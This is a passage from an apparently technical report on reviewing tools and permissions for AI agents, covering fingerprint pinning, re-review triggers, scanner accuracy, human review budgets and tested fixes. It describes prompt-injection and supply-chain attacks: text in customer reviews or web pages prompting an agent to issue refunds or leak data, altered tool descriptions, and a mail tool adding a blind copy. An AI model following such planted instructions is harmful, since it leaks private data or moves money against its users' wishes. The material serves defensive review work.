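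Li and colleagues attacked the chains that KnotScryer reported, using three agent programs and three models, and succeeded with 79.2% of them on average. With the model GLM-5.1, the success rate was 85.6% for KnotScryer's chains but only 16.5% for chains found by matching labels. Fewer than half of the chains that worked did so in all three agent programs, or with all three models.

The researchers' claim that these chains are invisible to single-skill scanners needs some care, because a separate single-skill scanner labeled every skill safe in only 13.7% of them. In the rest, at least one skill was not labeled safe, so a cautious reviewer might have looked at it anyway, though not necessarily for the right reason.

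A scanner that requires a path misses any connection it finds no evidence for. Nobody has measured how many risky combinations the Ben-Gurion scanner missed among the 1,587 skills, so the count of two is a minimum. The 47,075 from SkillReact is closer to a maximum for pairs of the 651 skills, although SkillReact could still miss a risky pair if a label is missing or the danger falls outside its ten forbidden sets.

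A path backed by evidence also makes a report easier to act on. A label match for the Slack pair would show only that one skill reads private data and the other sends data out, which is true of many useful pairs. With the path known, Gandhi and colleagues' system considered eight replacement skills for sending Slack messages. Only one worked with the user's agent and let the host enforce approval for each message. The user could switch to that skill, keep both functions and still approve shell commands in advance.

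## Reviewing again when tools and permissions change

An approval applies to the agent as it was on the day of the review. Afterwards, a server's author may rewrite a description, add a tool, update a package the server depends on, or hand the project to someone else. Inside the company, an employee may connect another credential, or an administrator may leave a temporary permission in place. Many of these changes are improvements, but the reviewer has not approved the agent as changed.

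### How an approved setup changes

Shen and colleagues list several ways a trusted server can become harmful. The server's author, or someone who has taken over the author's account, can replace the tool descriptions, redirect traffic to another address, add a back door to the code or pass on a compromised dependency. Either can also make many small changes, none of which looks alarming. A reviewer who compares each version only with the previous one might accept every step, so comparing with the last fully reviewed version is safer.

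Errico and colleagues report that almost all hosts enable new tools by default as soon as a server offers them. If a remote server adds a tool called delete_repository, the agent can use it at once, without anyone's approval.

A change on the user's own machine can have similar effects. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a file server that began to list a second folder it was allowed to access, although nobody had changed the server or its launch command. Someone had renamed a folder on the machine, which left a link in the path the server used.

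### What the registry records show

The Kraishan census of the public MCP registry found that 51.1% of servers with more than one version had changed their description, packages or remote addresses at least once. The registry records these three things for every version that an author publishes. In August 2026 it listed 21,643 servers, of which 8,900 had more than one version and 4,547 had made such a change. Kraishan matched versions by the server's registry name and compared each with the next, making 37,160 comparisons.

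| Change between versions | Servers | Share of the 8,900 |
|---|---|---|
| Description rewritten | 3,242 | 36.4% |
| Package added | 991 | 11.1% |
| Remote address added | 924 | 10.4% |
| Package removed | 840 | 9.4% |
| Remote address removed | 586 | 6.6% |
| Remote address moved to a different hostname | 370 | 4.2% |

Kraishan calls a change silent if the server's identifiers stay the same while its meaning or destination changes, and 40.6% of the servers had at least one silent change. Every rewritten description counts as silent, even one that only corrects a spelling mistake, so the figure is less alarming than it sounds.

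The 370 servers that moved to a different hostname (the part of a web address that names the machine) matter more for security. A company's data may now go to a machine that nobody there has considered, even though somebody approved the server's name. Kraishan expects that most of the moves were routine, but neither the registry nor the host can distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

Servers with silent changes also had about three times the odds of a high-severity finding from Kraishan's scanner, although a manual check confirmed only about half of the scanner's findings. Kraishan suggests that careless development may explain both the silent changes and the findings. Frequent changes are therefore a reason to look at a server's code, but only weak evidence that anything is wrong with it.

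The 51.1% figure excludes servers with only one published version. About 21% of all servers in the registry had changed. More importantly, the registry doesn't store tool definitions, so comparing versions could not show whether an author had poisoned a tool's description or added a delete function. Kraishan scanned the tool definitions he could recover from the servers' source code and found no poisoned descriptions, but he scanned the code only once, and his patterns could miss disguised instructions. A vendor can also change a remote server without publishing a new version. The comparison counts many harmless edits and misses some of the changes that reviewers most need to know about.

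Among servers that changed, the median time to the first change was zero days. Kraishan concludes that a review at installation typically describes a server that had already changed the same day. That would be true for someone who installed the server on the day of its first release, but someone who installs it months later reviews a later version.

Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, compared 120 snapshots of the same registry from 30 April to 28 July 2026. About three-quarters of the servers' entries never changed, and the most active 5% of servers accounted for 61% of the changes. Within 30 days, 11.9% of entries changed, but only 3.3% had a new description. These are again the registry's own descriptions, which are at most 100 characters long, not the tool descriptions that a model receives.

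New servers changed most often. In one group that Bharti could follow from the start, the rate fell from about one change per server every 50 days in the first week to one every 145 days by the tenth week. A company that can wait a couple of months before adopting a new server may need fewer reviews.

Bharti found that rechecking the servers that have changed most in the past works poorly. Rechecking the 5% that had changed most would have caught only about 20% of the known servers whose descriptions were later rewritten, because few servers had any earlier rewrite to rank them by. About half of the later rewrites were on servers new to the registry. Bharti recommends rechecking a description as soon as its text changes, and also checking every server at regular intervals. Checking a registry of 19,000 servers weekly means checking about 2,700 a day, while a company with forty servers can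 check all of them every morning.

### Pinning what the reviewer approved

Pinning means recording exactly what a reviewer approved and requiring a new decision before the agent uses anything else. It relies on a cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, a short string that a program calculates from a text or file. If even one character changes, the fingerprint changes.

1. When approving a tool, save its name, description, input format and any other text the model receives, exactly as the server sent them. Calculate a fingerprint of this text.
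2. For a local server, also record the package version, a fingerprint of the package file, and the exact version of every dependency. For a remote server, record the hostname.
3. Fetch the list of tools again each time the host starts the server and whenever the server announces a change, and recalculate the fingerprints.
4. If a fingerprint matches, let the tool run. If it differs, block the tool or ask for approval, showing the old and new text side by side.
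5. Block any tool that has no stored fingerprint until someone has reviewed it.
6. After a new approval, store the new fingerprint and keep the old text for later comparisons.

The comparison should use the same credentials as the review, since the list of tools can depend on them. According to Model Context Protocol (2026), the July revision of the standard no longer lets a server's list of tools vary between connections, which should reduce unexplained differences.

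Both fingerprints also have to come from text in the same form. When Bharti compared stored fingerprints with the registry, 34 of 781 apparent changes were false alarms, because only one of the two programs had removed spaces at the ends of the text. The comparison also showed why step 1 matters, because 747 of 18,543 verdicts from Bharti's own scanner applied to descriptions that the servers no longer published. About half of those verdicts were already out of date when the scanner issued them, because it had been reading an old copy of the registry.

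*ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) proposes an extension to MCP that adds a digital signature, so that a host can verify who wrote a tool's definition. The host asks for approval of every new version. If the text has changed but the version number has not, the host records possible tampering and asks again. It also detects when a server offers an older version than the approved one, which could bring back a flaw the author already fixed. The signature does not show that a definition is safe, because a dishonest author can sign a harmful one.

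If a tool that can send or delete something changes, blocking it is usually better than asking the user to approve the change. A user in the middle of other work will probably approve it, as Claude Code's users do with the great majority of permission requests. Errico and colleagues recommend telling the agent clearly that the tool is unavailable and asking an administrator to review it.

Pinning postmark-mcp to one of its first fifteen releases would have protected its users. Those whose software always installed the latest version received the malicious line automatically. But pinning also delays repairs. A company that had pinned a vulnerable version of mcp-remote would have kept the flaw until someone approved an update, so somebody has to follow security notices for every pinned package. Errico and colleagues want the full review repeated before each update. That is the safest rule,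 but it takes a lot of work, and a company that falls behind may be left running old software with known flaws. For a minor update, reading only the changes since the last full review would be a reasonable compromise.

### What pinning misses

A fingerprint covers only the text or file it was calculated from. Bhatt and colleagues give the example of a wallpaper tool whose provider later changes the code on its server so that the tool also uploads the user's financial documents, while its name, description and version number stay the same. They suggest adding a fingerprint of the service's API contract, the formal list of requests the service accepts. This would reveal a new kind of request, but a provider could add the secret upload without changing the contract.

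ChatGPT's apps have the same gap. When a developer submits an app, OpenAI imports the names and descriptions of its tools for review. According to a reply in the OpenAI developer forum thread *Clarification on MCP Server URL and Versioning During ChatGPT App Update Submission*, the list of tools is then locked, but every call still goes to the developer's live server. The developer can therefore change what a tool does without changing the locked list.

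Chen and colleagues measured how often a tool's behaviour changes while its version stays the same. They sent the same requests to 59 tools from 16 real servers eleven times over eleven weeks, and seven tools gave answers that differed by more than their normal variation. Three were weather tools, whose data changes anyway. One recommended pages from AWS's documentation, and its answers moved further from the originals, reaching the maximum distance on the researchers' scale by day 55. The other three changed after the researchers reinstalled the tools' servers at the same versions. Those servers accept a range of versions of another package, and the reinstallation brought in a different version, which changed the wording of some error messages.

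The researchers found no sign of malice in any of the seven. Pinning every dependency should prevent changes like the last three, but the documentation tool depends on a service that its users cannot pin.

ProbeID, the researchers' own system, checks a tool's behaviour directly. When a tool is approved, ProbeID stores its outputs for a set of test inputs. It later sends some of those inputs again and compares the outputs, ignoring details such as timestamps. In one experiment, the researchers replaced tools with altered copies that had identical descriptions. The agent received wrong values in 15 of 16 tasks without the check and in 9 with it. The remaining errors came from two tools whose test inputs never triggered the altered behaviour.

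The check also makes up to 512 real calls per tool, so a tool that changes anything needs a sandbox. When the researchers applied a setting with fewer calls to the 59 real tools, it flagged three of the seven that had changed and one that had only timed out. The check can't detect an effect that never appears in the answer. It would probably have passed postmark-mcp, because a tool can send a blind copy and still return its usual confirmation.

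### What should trigger a new review

A program can detect most changes, but detecting a change doesn't settle whether it is acceptable.

| Trigger | Can a machine settle it? | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| A description or input format changes | Only if the difference is in spacing | A person reads the changed text |
| A server offers a new tool | No | A program blocks it until a person has reviewed it and the whole set |
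| A server withdraws a tool | Yes | A program updates the inventory |
| A package or dependency has a new version | No | A program scans it, and a person reads changes that affect credentials, the network or the shell |
| A remote server moves to a new hostname | No | A person confirms the move with the vendor through another channel |
| A server has a new owner | No | A person decides whether to trust the owner |
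| Someone adds a credential or widens its scope | No | A program lists the added actions, and a person checks whether the task needs them |
| Someone edits a formal permission policy | Yes, if a solver proves that the new policy allows nothing extra | Otherwise, a person examines the newly allowed requests |
| The agent gets a new model | No | A program repeats the tests of known combinations, and a person judges the results |
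| The agent gets new users or a new purpose | No | A person repeats the manual review |
| A temporary permission reaches its end date | Yes | A program removes it |
| The agent has not used a permission for a set period | No | A program lists it, and the owner decides |

A change of owner is the hardest of these to notice. The public registry ties each name to a GitHub account or a web domain, so a stranger cannot simply claim an abandoned name. But whoever buys or breaks into the account also gets the name. Bharti recorded 778 cases in which a server disappeared from the registry and returned, 12 of them with a different description. The data does not show whether any had changed owners.

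A new model belongs in the table because, in the tests by Xie and colleagues, the same pair of skills caused harm with some models and almost none with others.

### One added tool reopens the check of the whole set

When an agent gets a new tool, the reviewer has to check the tool by itself and then search again for dangerous combinations. The same applies when an existing tool gains access to new data or a new way to send data out.

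Suppose the company has closed the support agent's four unattended routes by restricting fetch_page to its own website, where only staff write pages. The tool no longer brings in strangers' text or sends requests to outsiders. Untrusted content now enters only through read_reviews, and data can leave only through send_email and post_message, both of which require a person's approval. That leaves 1 × 2 × 2 = 4 routes, none of them unattended.

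The company then adds a seventh tool, track_parcel, which opens a tracking link from a customer's message and returns the text of the page. It needs both the untrusted and the outbound labels because, like fetch_page before the restriction, it can open a stranger's page and leak data through the address. The tool seems harmless when reviewed alone, since it has no credentials and reads only public pages.

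| Tools | Untrusted input | Private data | Outbound | Routes | Routes that need no approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six tools, with fetch_page restricted | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| With track_parcel opening any link | 2 | 2 | 3 | 12 | 4 |
| With track_parcel taking a ticket number | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |

Adding track_parcel undoes the earlier repair completely. SkillReact's installation check would give no warning, for the same reason that it would have allowed fetch_page.

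The last row shows a version that the company could accept. The tool takes a ticket number, finds the parcel number in the order, requests the parcel's status from the delivery company and returns one of a few fixed phrases. The agent can no longer choose where the request goes or what it contains, and it no longer receives text written by strangers.

### Permissions that outlast their purpose

Some permissions become excessive when the work that justified them ends. Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done* reports on a survey by Delinea, a vendor of access-control software, in which 42% of IT and security leaders said their organisations had no automatic way to remove an AI tool's access when a session ended. Some organisations leave credentials active until an audit, and others rely on employees to disconnect tools.

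Delinea benefits if companies worry about this, so the figure needs some caution. It also doesn't show how many agents kept access they no longer needed, because a company without automatic removal may still remove access by hand.

The simplest remedy is to set an end date when granting the permission. If an administrator gives read_file a second folder for a product recall, the permission can end on Friday unless somebody renews it and gives a reason. The program that removes the permission should also end the agent's current session. Help Net Security notes that an open session may continue to work after someone revokes the credential.

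Short end dates suit exceptions like this one. A permission that the agent uses every day needs a longer period and a warning to its owner before it ends, or the agent will stop working without notice. When renewals are frequent, people start to renew without reading, as they do with frequent approval requests.

Logs can help find unused permissions that never had an end date. A program lists everything the agent may do, removes whatever the agent did during, say, the past 90 days, and sends the rest to the owner. The program should use the services' logs as well as the host's, because the host may record only that the agent called search_customers, while the database's log can show that the agent's account has never used its right to delete records.

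The danger is that a rarely used permission may still be necessary. If the agent needs a permission at random times, on average r times a year, the probability that a log covering d days shows no use is:

P(no use) = e^(−rd/365)

If an agent needs a permission about once a month, there is a 5% chance that a 90-day log will show no use of it. If the agent needs it about once a year, the chance is 78%, or 37% with a full year's log. Suppose the support agent uses post_message only to warn staff about a dangerous product, which happens about once a year. A program that removed every permission unused for 90 days would almost certainly remove this one, and nobody would notice until the agent failed to send a warning.

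Before anyone removes a permission, the owner should therefore say what would fail without it. If the owner isn't sure, the administrator can disable the permission in a way that is easy to reverse and have the host alert a person whenever the agent tries to use it. For a rare but urgent action such as the product warning, it is safer to keep the permission and require approval for each use.

A log entry showing that an agent used a permission does not prove that the agent needs it either. If a planted instruction led the agent to open a staff appraisal last month, the log would still show its access to that folder as used.

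## Combining automated and manual review

A request for review may concern a new agent, a new tool or a change to an existing one. Somebody has to decide which checks each request goes through and how much of the reviewers' time it should get. Programs miss many problems, and people can read only a few requests carefully. A process that uses both should therefore save people's time for the cases that need it, while leaving a chance to catch what the programs get wrong.

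### One procedure with eight decisions

| Step | Who or what decides | Possible decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Inventory | A program, from the requester's entry | Complete, or back to the requester |
| 2. Hard rules | A program | Refuse, or continue |
| 3. Scan | A program | Flagged, nothing found, or unknown |
| 4. Combination check | A program, using labels a person has checked | New route, no new route, or unknown |
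| 5. Human review | A security reviewer, with the data's owner | Grant, fix or refuse |
| 6. Fix | The reviewer, with the agent's owner | Remove, narrow, replace, patch or require approval |
| 7. Test of the fix | Someone who did not design it | Works, works partly, or fails |
| 8. Dated record | The business owner | Accept the remaining risk until a set date, or not |

The requester fills in the inventory because they know what the tool is for. A program then compares their entry with the list of tools the server returns and sends back any request with a gap.

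Hard rules come next because they take little computation and always give the same answer. They can block a request but never approve one. If a rule wrongly blocks a tool, the person who requested it will soon complain, whereas a wrong approval may go unnoticed until it does harm. The guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre suggests suitable rules, such as allowing agents to use only approved tools in approved versions and forbidding them to change their own permissions. A rule should block requests only if it is rarely wrong. In Kraishan's check, the rule for packages with no fixed version was right 93% of the time, so it could block requests. The rule for command injection was right 17% of the time, so it should only flag them.

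The combination check covers every request that the hard rules let through, including those with a clean scan.

A person then reviews requests that the scanner flagged, requests with an unknown result, requests that open a new route, all high-consequence requests, and a random sample of the rest. The company should define "high-consequence" in advance. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and says that designers or operators, never the agent, should decide when a person must approve an action. A workable definition covers any tool that can move money, delete records, change permissions, send data outside the company or read data whose loss would be serious.

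The security reviewer judges the agent's access, but the data's owner often knows better whether the task should use that data. Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio, quoted by Help Net Security, argues that the business leader who approved the use should be responsible for the outcome and the security chief for the limits on the agent. This division makes sense because the business leader benefits from the tool and can weigh that benefit against the remaining risk.

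Low-consequence tools with a clean scan and no new route can go into use without human review unless the sample includes them. Their record should show that no person has reviewed them, and a program should scan them again whenever the tool or the scanner changes.

### One request from start to finish

In a hypothetical example, a support team wants its agent to refund the delivery charge when a parcel arrives late. A payment company offers a tool for this, issue_refund, on its own server. The team requests the tool with a credential that can refund any amount on any order. The request fails a hard rule because nothing outside the model limits the amount. The team applies again with a credential that the payment company caps at €10 per refund.

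The scanner finds nothing wrong with the description but cannot read the code on the payment company's server, so the result is unknown. The combination check finds that strangers' text in reviews could lead the agent to issue refunds. The request would go to a person anyway, because the tool moves money. The reviewer asks the company's developers to put a small tool of their own in front of the payment server, and a colleague tests it. The record reads:

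> Version 1.0 of issue_refund, reviewed on 7 October 2026, refunds the delivery charge on late parcels. The scan found nothing in the tool's description, but the payment company's code is unknown. If the agent can also read reviews and tickets, text in them can prompt a refund. To limit this risk, the tool takes a ticket number and refunds only that order's delivery charge, once, if the delivery company's record shows a late arrival. In tests, attempts to refund an on-time order, issue a second refund and refund a larger amount all failed, while one legitimate refund worked. A wrong delivery record could still cost up to €10 per order, a risk the head of customer support accepts until 7 April 2027.

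### Why an early filter should not clear a tool

Some scanners use quick checks to select skills for closer review. Gandhi and colleagues compared their own scanner with two such scanners, AgentSkillsScanner and SkillSieve, on 556 skills. An early static filter had passed as safe more than 97% of the problem skills that these two missed, so those skills never reached the language model that might have recognised them. Most of the missed skills were suspicious or carelessly written, without obvious signs of malice. Reviewers can use a quick filter to choose which requests to examine first, but a later check should still be able to flag anything the filter passed.

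Unknown results need the same care. When Xiong and Zhang searched skills for privileged capabilities, they recorded a capability as "present" if a rule matched, "absent" if no rule matched in a readable skill, and "unknown" if the program could not read the skill properly. They never counted an unknown as absent. Many scanners' reports make it easy to confuse the two, because an empty list of findings looks the same whether the scanner found nothing or never ran. For instance, when a user refuses to let Snyk's Agent Scan start a server, the scanner records an error for that server and doesn't analyse its tools. A program that counted only the findings would treat the server as clean.

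Sending unknowns to a person takes little work if they are rare. ClawHub's language-model scanner gave a usable result for 99.42% of the registry, which would leave about two unknowns in 300 requests. The Ben-Gurion scanner skipped its model review for 34 of 1,587 skills because they were too long, or about six in 300. Companies whose agents mainly use remote servers will have many more unknowns, because their scanners cannot read the vendors' code. These companies could treat each vendor's code as a single, permanent unknown, review the vendor once, and rely on limits on what the credential can access.

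### A monthly budget

The following example shows how much human time different plans take. It assumes that:

- the company receives 300 requests a month, of which 30 (10%) have a real problem;
- a human review takes three hours and always gives the right answer;
- the scanner performs as ClawHub's language-model scanner did in Xiong and Zhang's test, with a recall of 61.06% and a false-positive rate of 18.72%;
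- one request in five is high-consequence, and problems are equally common, and equally easy for the scanner to find, in these and other requests.

Reviewing all 300 requests by hand, at three hours each, takes 900 hours, or six people who each review for 150 hours a month. The scanner would flag about 18 of the 30 bad requests and 51 of the 270 acceptable ones. Reviewing only those 69 would take 207 hours but miss the 12 or so bad requests that the scanner didn't flag.

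The company can also review a random 10% of the 231 requests that the scanner passed. These 23 reviews add 69 hours and find only about one more problem, but they let the company estimate how many problems the scanner misses.

| Plan | Reviews | Hours | Problems found | Problems missed | High-consequence problems missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review everything | 300 | 900 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Flagged requests only | 69 | 207 | 18 | 12 | 2 |
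| Flagged requests and 10% of the rest | 92 | 276 | 19 | 11 | 2 |
| All high-consequence requests, other flagged requests and 10% of the rest | 134 | 402 | 22 | 8 | 0 |

Reviewing every high-consequence request takes 126 hours more than the plan with the sample and finds only two or three more problems, but two of those are in tools that could move money or leak customer records. Reviewers can also measure the scanner better, because each month they see about 65 rather than 23 of the requests it passed.

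One month's sample gives little information about how many problems the scanner misses. With 12 missed problems among 231 requests, a sample of 23 would contain none of them in more than a quarter of months, and a manager might conclude that the scanner misses nothing. After a year, the company would have reviewed 276 such requests and found about 14 problems. It could then estimate that the scanner misses between about 7 and 19 problems a month. Each problem found may also lead to a new rule for the scanner.

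The assumption that human review is perfect matters most. If reviewers recognised only 80% of the problems in what they reviewed, reviewing everything would still miss six a month, and the last plan would miss about 13. Reviewers would also overlook some of the problems the scanner had missed, so the sample would make the scanner look better than it is. The hours exclude fixes and tests, which could take longer than the reviews.

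The scanner's rates are uncertain too. Across the 95% interval for recall alone, the number of missed problems ranges from 9 to 14. A company should replace these rates with its own as soon as its samples are large enough.

### Choosing a fix

| Fix | What changes | Main cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove | The agent loses the tool | Part of the task may stop working | Another tool provides the same action |
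| Narrow | The tool or its credential allows fewer actions | Someone has to build and maintain the limit | The limit covers one route but not another |
| Replace | Another tool does the same job | A new author to trust and a new review | The replacement has faults of its own |
| Patch | Someone corrects the code or instructions | The company has to maintain its own copy | An update restores the fault |
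| Require approval | A person decides on each call | Delay and interruptions | People approve without reading |

As in the manual review, removal suits a tool the task doesn't need, narrowing is usually the next choice, and approval is for rare and serious actions. Replacement makes sense when the fault is in code the company can't change or doesn't want to maintain.

Some products sold as fixes only report a problem. Michael Scott, the security chief interviewed by Help Net Security, suggests asking vendors to show what happens when an authorised agent requests data its task doesn't need. The system might block the access or only report it afterwards.

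The Ben-Gurion scanner includes a program that recommends fixes. For a fault in code, it first looks for a replacement skill, to avoid editing the existing code. It pins the replacement to one version, checks that it works with the user's agent and scans it. If no replacement is suitable, it offers to patch the code and does so only if the user agrees. For a fault in a skill's instructions, it proposes new wording. It can also recommend changing the agent's settings, and it warns about side effects, such as new approval requests for unrelated commands.

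Gandhi and colleagues applied this program to the 53 confirmed findings in single skills and the two risky combinations:

| Recommended fix | Findings |
|---|---|
| Replace the skill | 13 |
| Replace the skill and change a setting | 1 |
| Patch the code | 4 |
| Patch the instructions | 17 |
| Patch the instructions and change a setting | 20 |

In 21 cases, editing or replacing the skill was not enough, so the program also recommended changing the host's settings. A security team that can edit skills but not settings would have had weaker protection in those cases.

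### Why telling the agent to ask first is only a partial fix

A common patch adds a sentence such as "ask the user before sending". Gandhi and colleagues count this patch on its own as partial, because planted text may lead the agent to ignore the sentence. If the host enforces approval instead, planted text can't make the call go through before a person responds.

The Slack combination shows how much this can narrow the choice. Of the eight replacement skills the program considered, three had no approval step, one offered only an optional review of drafts, and two merely told the agent to ask for confirmation. Slack had published both the skill the program recommended and one of the last two, so a reviewer who chose a skill because it was official could have picked the wrong one.

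### Testing the fix

Gandhi and colleagues applied each fix to an exact copy of the skill in a sandbox. They repeated the original attack three times and refused any approval it needed. They then ran the skill's legitimate task and granted the approvals it needed. The fixes were effective for 47 of the 55 findings and partly effective for six. The sandbox's network limits prevented the team from installing the replacement skills for the other two. The legitimate task still worked in all 53 cases they could test.

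This result is encouraging, but fewer than 47 of the 55 fixes might hold up against a determined attacker. The researchers tested each fix against one known attack that they had written themselves, not against an attacker who tries new wording after a failure. They also played the user and always refused the harmful action. Where a fix depends on approval, the test shows that the host prompts the user for approval, but not that a busy employee would refuse.

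Three failed attacks are also weak evidence on their own. The Slack attack had worked in only two of 12 runs with GPT-5.2-Codex before any fix. At that rate, three attempts in a row would fail 58% of the time even without a fix ((10/12)³ ≈ 0.58). A tester would need 17 failures in a row to reduce that chance below 5%. Gandhi and colleagues therefore required evidence that the fix itself had taken effect, such as the host blocking the call or asking for approval.

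A company can test its own fixes in the same way:

1. Repeat the attack and check the log for the point at which the fix stopped it.
2. Reword the attack, and try to cause the same harm with another tool.
3. Run the legitimate task.
4. Run the tasks of any other agent or skill that uses the setting.
5. Repeat the combination check, because a replacement may have capabilities that the old tool lacked.

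If a fix works only partly, this should be recorded, and the business owner has to decide whether to accept the remaining risk. If the fix fails, the request goes back to the reviewer. The Australian Cyber Security Centre also recommends being able to return to a known good version, which helps when a fix is later found to have broken something.

### How the combined process goes wrong

Reviewers may rely too much on a clean scan. A reviewer with 20 requests to read will be tempted to skim one marked "no issues found". The evidence for this in reviews of agents' tools is indirect. Xiong and Zhang's annotators found problems in skills that the three scanners had passed, and reviewers who trusted those scans would have missed all of them. In the audit of SkillReact, the person who saw two models' verdicts before judging never overruled them when the models agreed.

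Reviewers can also take the precaution suggested for that audit and write down a verdict before they open the scan report. They can change the verdict afterwards if they give a reason. This takes somewhat longer, because the report might have pointed them to the suspicious line at once. But it lets the company count how often reviewers drop a concern after seeing a clean scan, and check whether they were right to. Mixing the random sample with the flagged requests also helps, because reviewers then cannot tell which are which.

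A listing in a registry can create the same false confidence. Errico and colleagues note that the MCP registry requires server authors only to prove that they own a GitHub account or web domain, and does not require a code review or malware scan. Users may still assume that somebody has checked the listed servers.

Too many alerts are also a problem. In the budget above, about three out of four flags are false alarms, and some scanners flag far more. SkillSpector flagged almost half of the skills on ClawHub. At that rate it would flag about 146 of the 300 requests, and a team with 207 hours would have less than an hour and a half for each instead of three. The team might then read faster and miss real problems. It would do better to review the high-consequence requests first and withhold access for the rest until someone has time to review them. Grouping duplicates also helps. The 53 confirmed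 findings in the Ben-Gurion study described only 41 separate flaws.

Scanning can also disclose confidential information. Agent Scan sends skills and descriptions to Snyk, although Snyk says that it does not store or log the contents and results of tool calls. A skill for handling fraud complaints might explain which refunds the company never checks. Other scanners that use a hosted language model carry the same risk. The Ben-Gurion team, for example, sent the text of public skills to a model that NVIDIA hosts. The owner of the information should decide whether a vendor may receive it. If not, the company can run a model on its own machines or have a person read the text, and the result of the review is unknown until it does.

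Exceptions are another weak point because they often become permanent. A team may need a tool before its review is complete, so someone grants temporary access. Nandakumara told Help Net Security that organisations plan to restrict an agent once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes." In a survey described in the same article, 62% of respondents agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards.

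Each exception needs an owner and, like any temporary permission, an end date that a program enforces. A company that grants five exceptions a month and ends none has 60 after a year, but if each lasts at most 90 days, it never has more than about 15. Someone more senior than the person who granted an exception should decide whether to renew it a second time, because by then it has become the normal arrangement.

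### Testing the process with planted faults

The random sample shows what the scanner misses if the reviewers judge it correctly. To measure how often they are right, a coordinator submits tools with known faults as ordinary requests and records which step stops each tool.

| Planted fault | Step that should stop it |
|---|---|
| A package with no fixed version | Hard rules |
| A description that tells the agent to read a private file | Scan |
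| A harmless skill that is too long for the scanner | Scan, with an unknown result that sends it to a person |
| A tool that opens any link, for an agent that reads customer records | Combination check |
| An email tool that adds a blind copy to a fixed address | Human review |
| A fix that only tells the agent to ask first | Test of the fix |
| An exception whose end date was yesterday | Dated record |

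If a later step catches the fault, the process has worked, but the earlier step that missed it needs attention. The coordinator should also submit some well-made tools, since a reviewer who rejects every tool would catch every fault.

The planted tools must not put anything real at risk. They should hold no working credentials, and the coordinator should be able to withdraw them before anyone connects them to a live agent. A fake credential, or canary, like those in Gandhi and colleagues' attack tests, can show whether someone has run a planted tool with access to the network.

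Snyk supplies a deliberately vulnerable MCP server with Agent Scan. Scanning it is a convenient first test of whether the scanner is running and whether its alerts reach anyone. But Snyk provides the server to demonstrate problems that Agent Scan finds, so detecting them is little evidence that the scanner would find other faults.

Suppose the coordinator plants 20 faults for human review over a year, and the reviewers catch 16 of them, or 80%, in 60 hours of review. The true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere between 58% and 92%. The company can use the 80% figure to correct its estimate of what the scanner misses. If reviewers recognised 11 problems in a year's random sample, the sample probably contained about 14 (11 ÷ 0.8). That may still be too low, because real problems may be harder to spot than planted ones.

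### How this compares with official guidance

The joint guidance that CISA and its partners released in May 2026 supports most of these steps. It recommends a trusted registry of third-party components and an approved list of tools and versions that someone regularly verifies. It also recommends that agents stop and refer uncertain cases to a person, which is the same principle as never counting an unknown as safe. A person should approve actions where a mistake would do serious harm, such as deleting critical records or sending data out of the network. Audits should combine human review with automated log analysis. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's text also recommends writing tool descriptions in a standard format without persuasive language, which a company could do for any description it can replace.

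The agencies are more cautious than the procedure above in saying that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Under that advice, an agent that reads customer records and issues refunds would be hard to justify, however thorough its review. A company that deploys one anyway should record who made the decision and why.

They recommend requiring approval from several agents for actions with moderate stakes, but this helps only if the agents make their mistakes independently. Several copies of one model may all accept the same planted text.

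The guidance also warns that analysing components one by one is not enough. It suggests System-Theoretic Process Analysis, an engineering method that starts from the losses an organisation wants to prevent and works back to the actions and interactions that could cause them. This is a broader form of the combination check that can include people and procedures as well as tools. It takes much more work than counting routes, so it suits a payment system better than a meeting scheduler.

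OWASP, a non-profit foundation known for its lists of software risks, announced a list of the ten main risks of agentic applications in December (OWASP, 2025). The list includes tool misuse, abuse of identity and privileges, and supply-chain weaknesses. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* explains that tool misuse includes "unsafe chaining" of legitimate tools, so the list covers risky combinations as well as faulty tools. Such a list is useful for checking that the planted faults cover the main kinds of risk.

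The other document, OWASP's *A Practical Guide for Securely Using Third-Party MCP Servers 1.0* (2025), emphasises least privilege, sandboxing, approval workflows and human oversight. SC Media's *MCP servers emerge as new supply chain risk as real attacks accelerate* summarises the guide's principles as understanding what a server may do, restricting and validating its behaviour, and monitoring it continuously. Bastion's *OWASP MCP Security Guide* calls the approval workflow the most practical part, and describes it as reviewing the code and description, scanning dependencies and getting sign-off from security staff. Bastion sells help with such workflows, but its warning that many start-ups skip them is plausible.

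The Center for Internet Security, a US non-profit, takes a similar position. Its *Securing the Integration Protocol* describes a guide that requires approved lists, a recorded baseline of each server's capabilities, and refusal of new capabilities by default. In the procedure above, the hard rules and the dated record meet these requirements.

The joint guidance recommends controls but does not specify how many requests to review or how to measure what the process misses. A company could follow every recommendation with a scanner that finds 20% of problems and reviewers who approve everything, and its paperwork would look the same as that of a company with effective review. The random sample and the planted faults would reveal these failures.

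### Mostly automated or mostly manual

One reason to rely mainly on programs is that they can check far more than people can. The Ben-Gurion scanner took about two hours of processing to check 1,587 skills, including the review by a language model and the validation. At three hours per skill, people would need more than 4,700 hours. Programs can also repeat a check every morning without fatigue. In Anthropic's study of approval requests, professional testers rejected far fewer dangerous commands than a classifier did, so adding a person doesn't always make a review safer.

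The case for relying mainly on people is that the hardest questions are often about the business. For example, a scanner cannot determine whether a support agent has a good reason to email a second address. Scanners also do worse on unfamiliar tools, which usually include a company's own. Attackers can test their work against a public scanner until it passes, but it is harder for them to prepare for a reviewer who knows the business.

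About 5% of the requests that the scanner passed have a real problem, so a reviewer who spends three hours on each request would need about 59 hours to find a problem. Human review of these requests is worthwhile if a missed problem would cost the company more than 59 hours of a reviewer's time. A leak of customer records would cost far more, but a faulty tool that reads public weather data in a sandbox probably would not. If only 2% of all requests had a problem, finding one among those the scanner passed would take about 310 hours, which would still cost the company much less than a serious leak.

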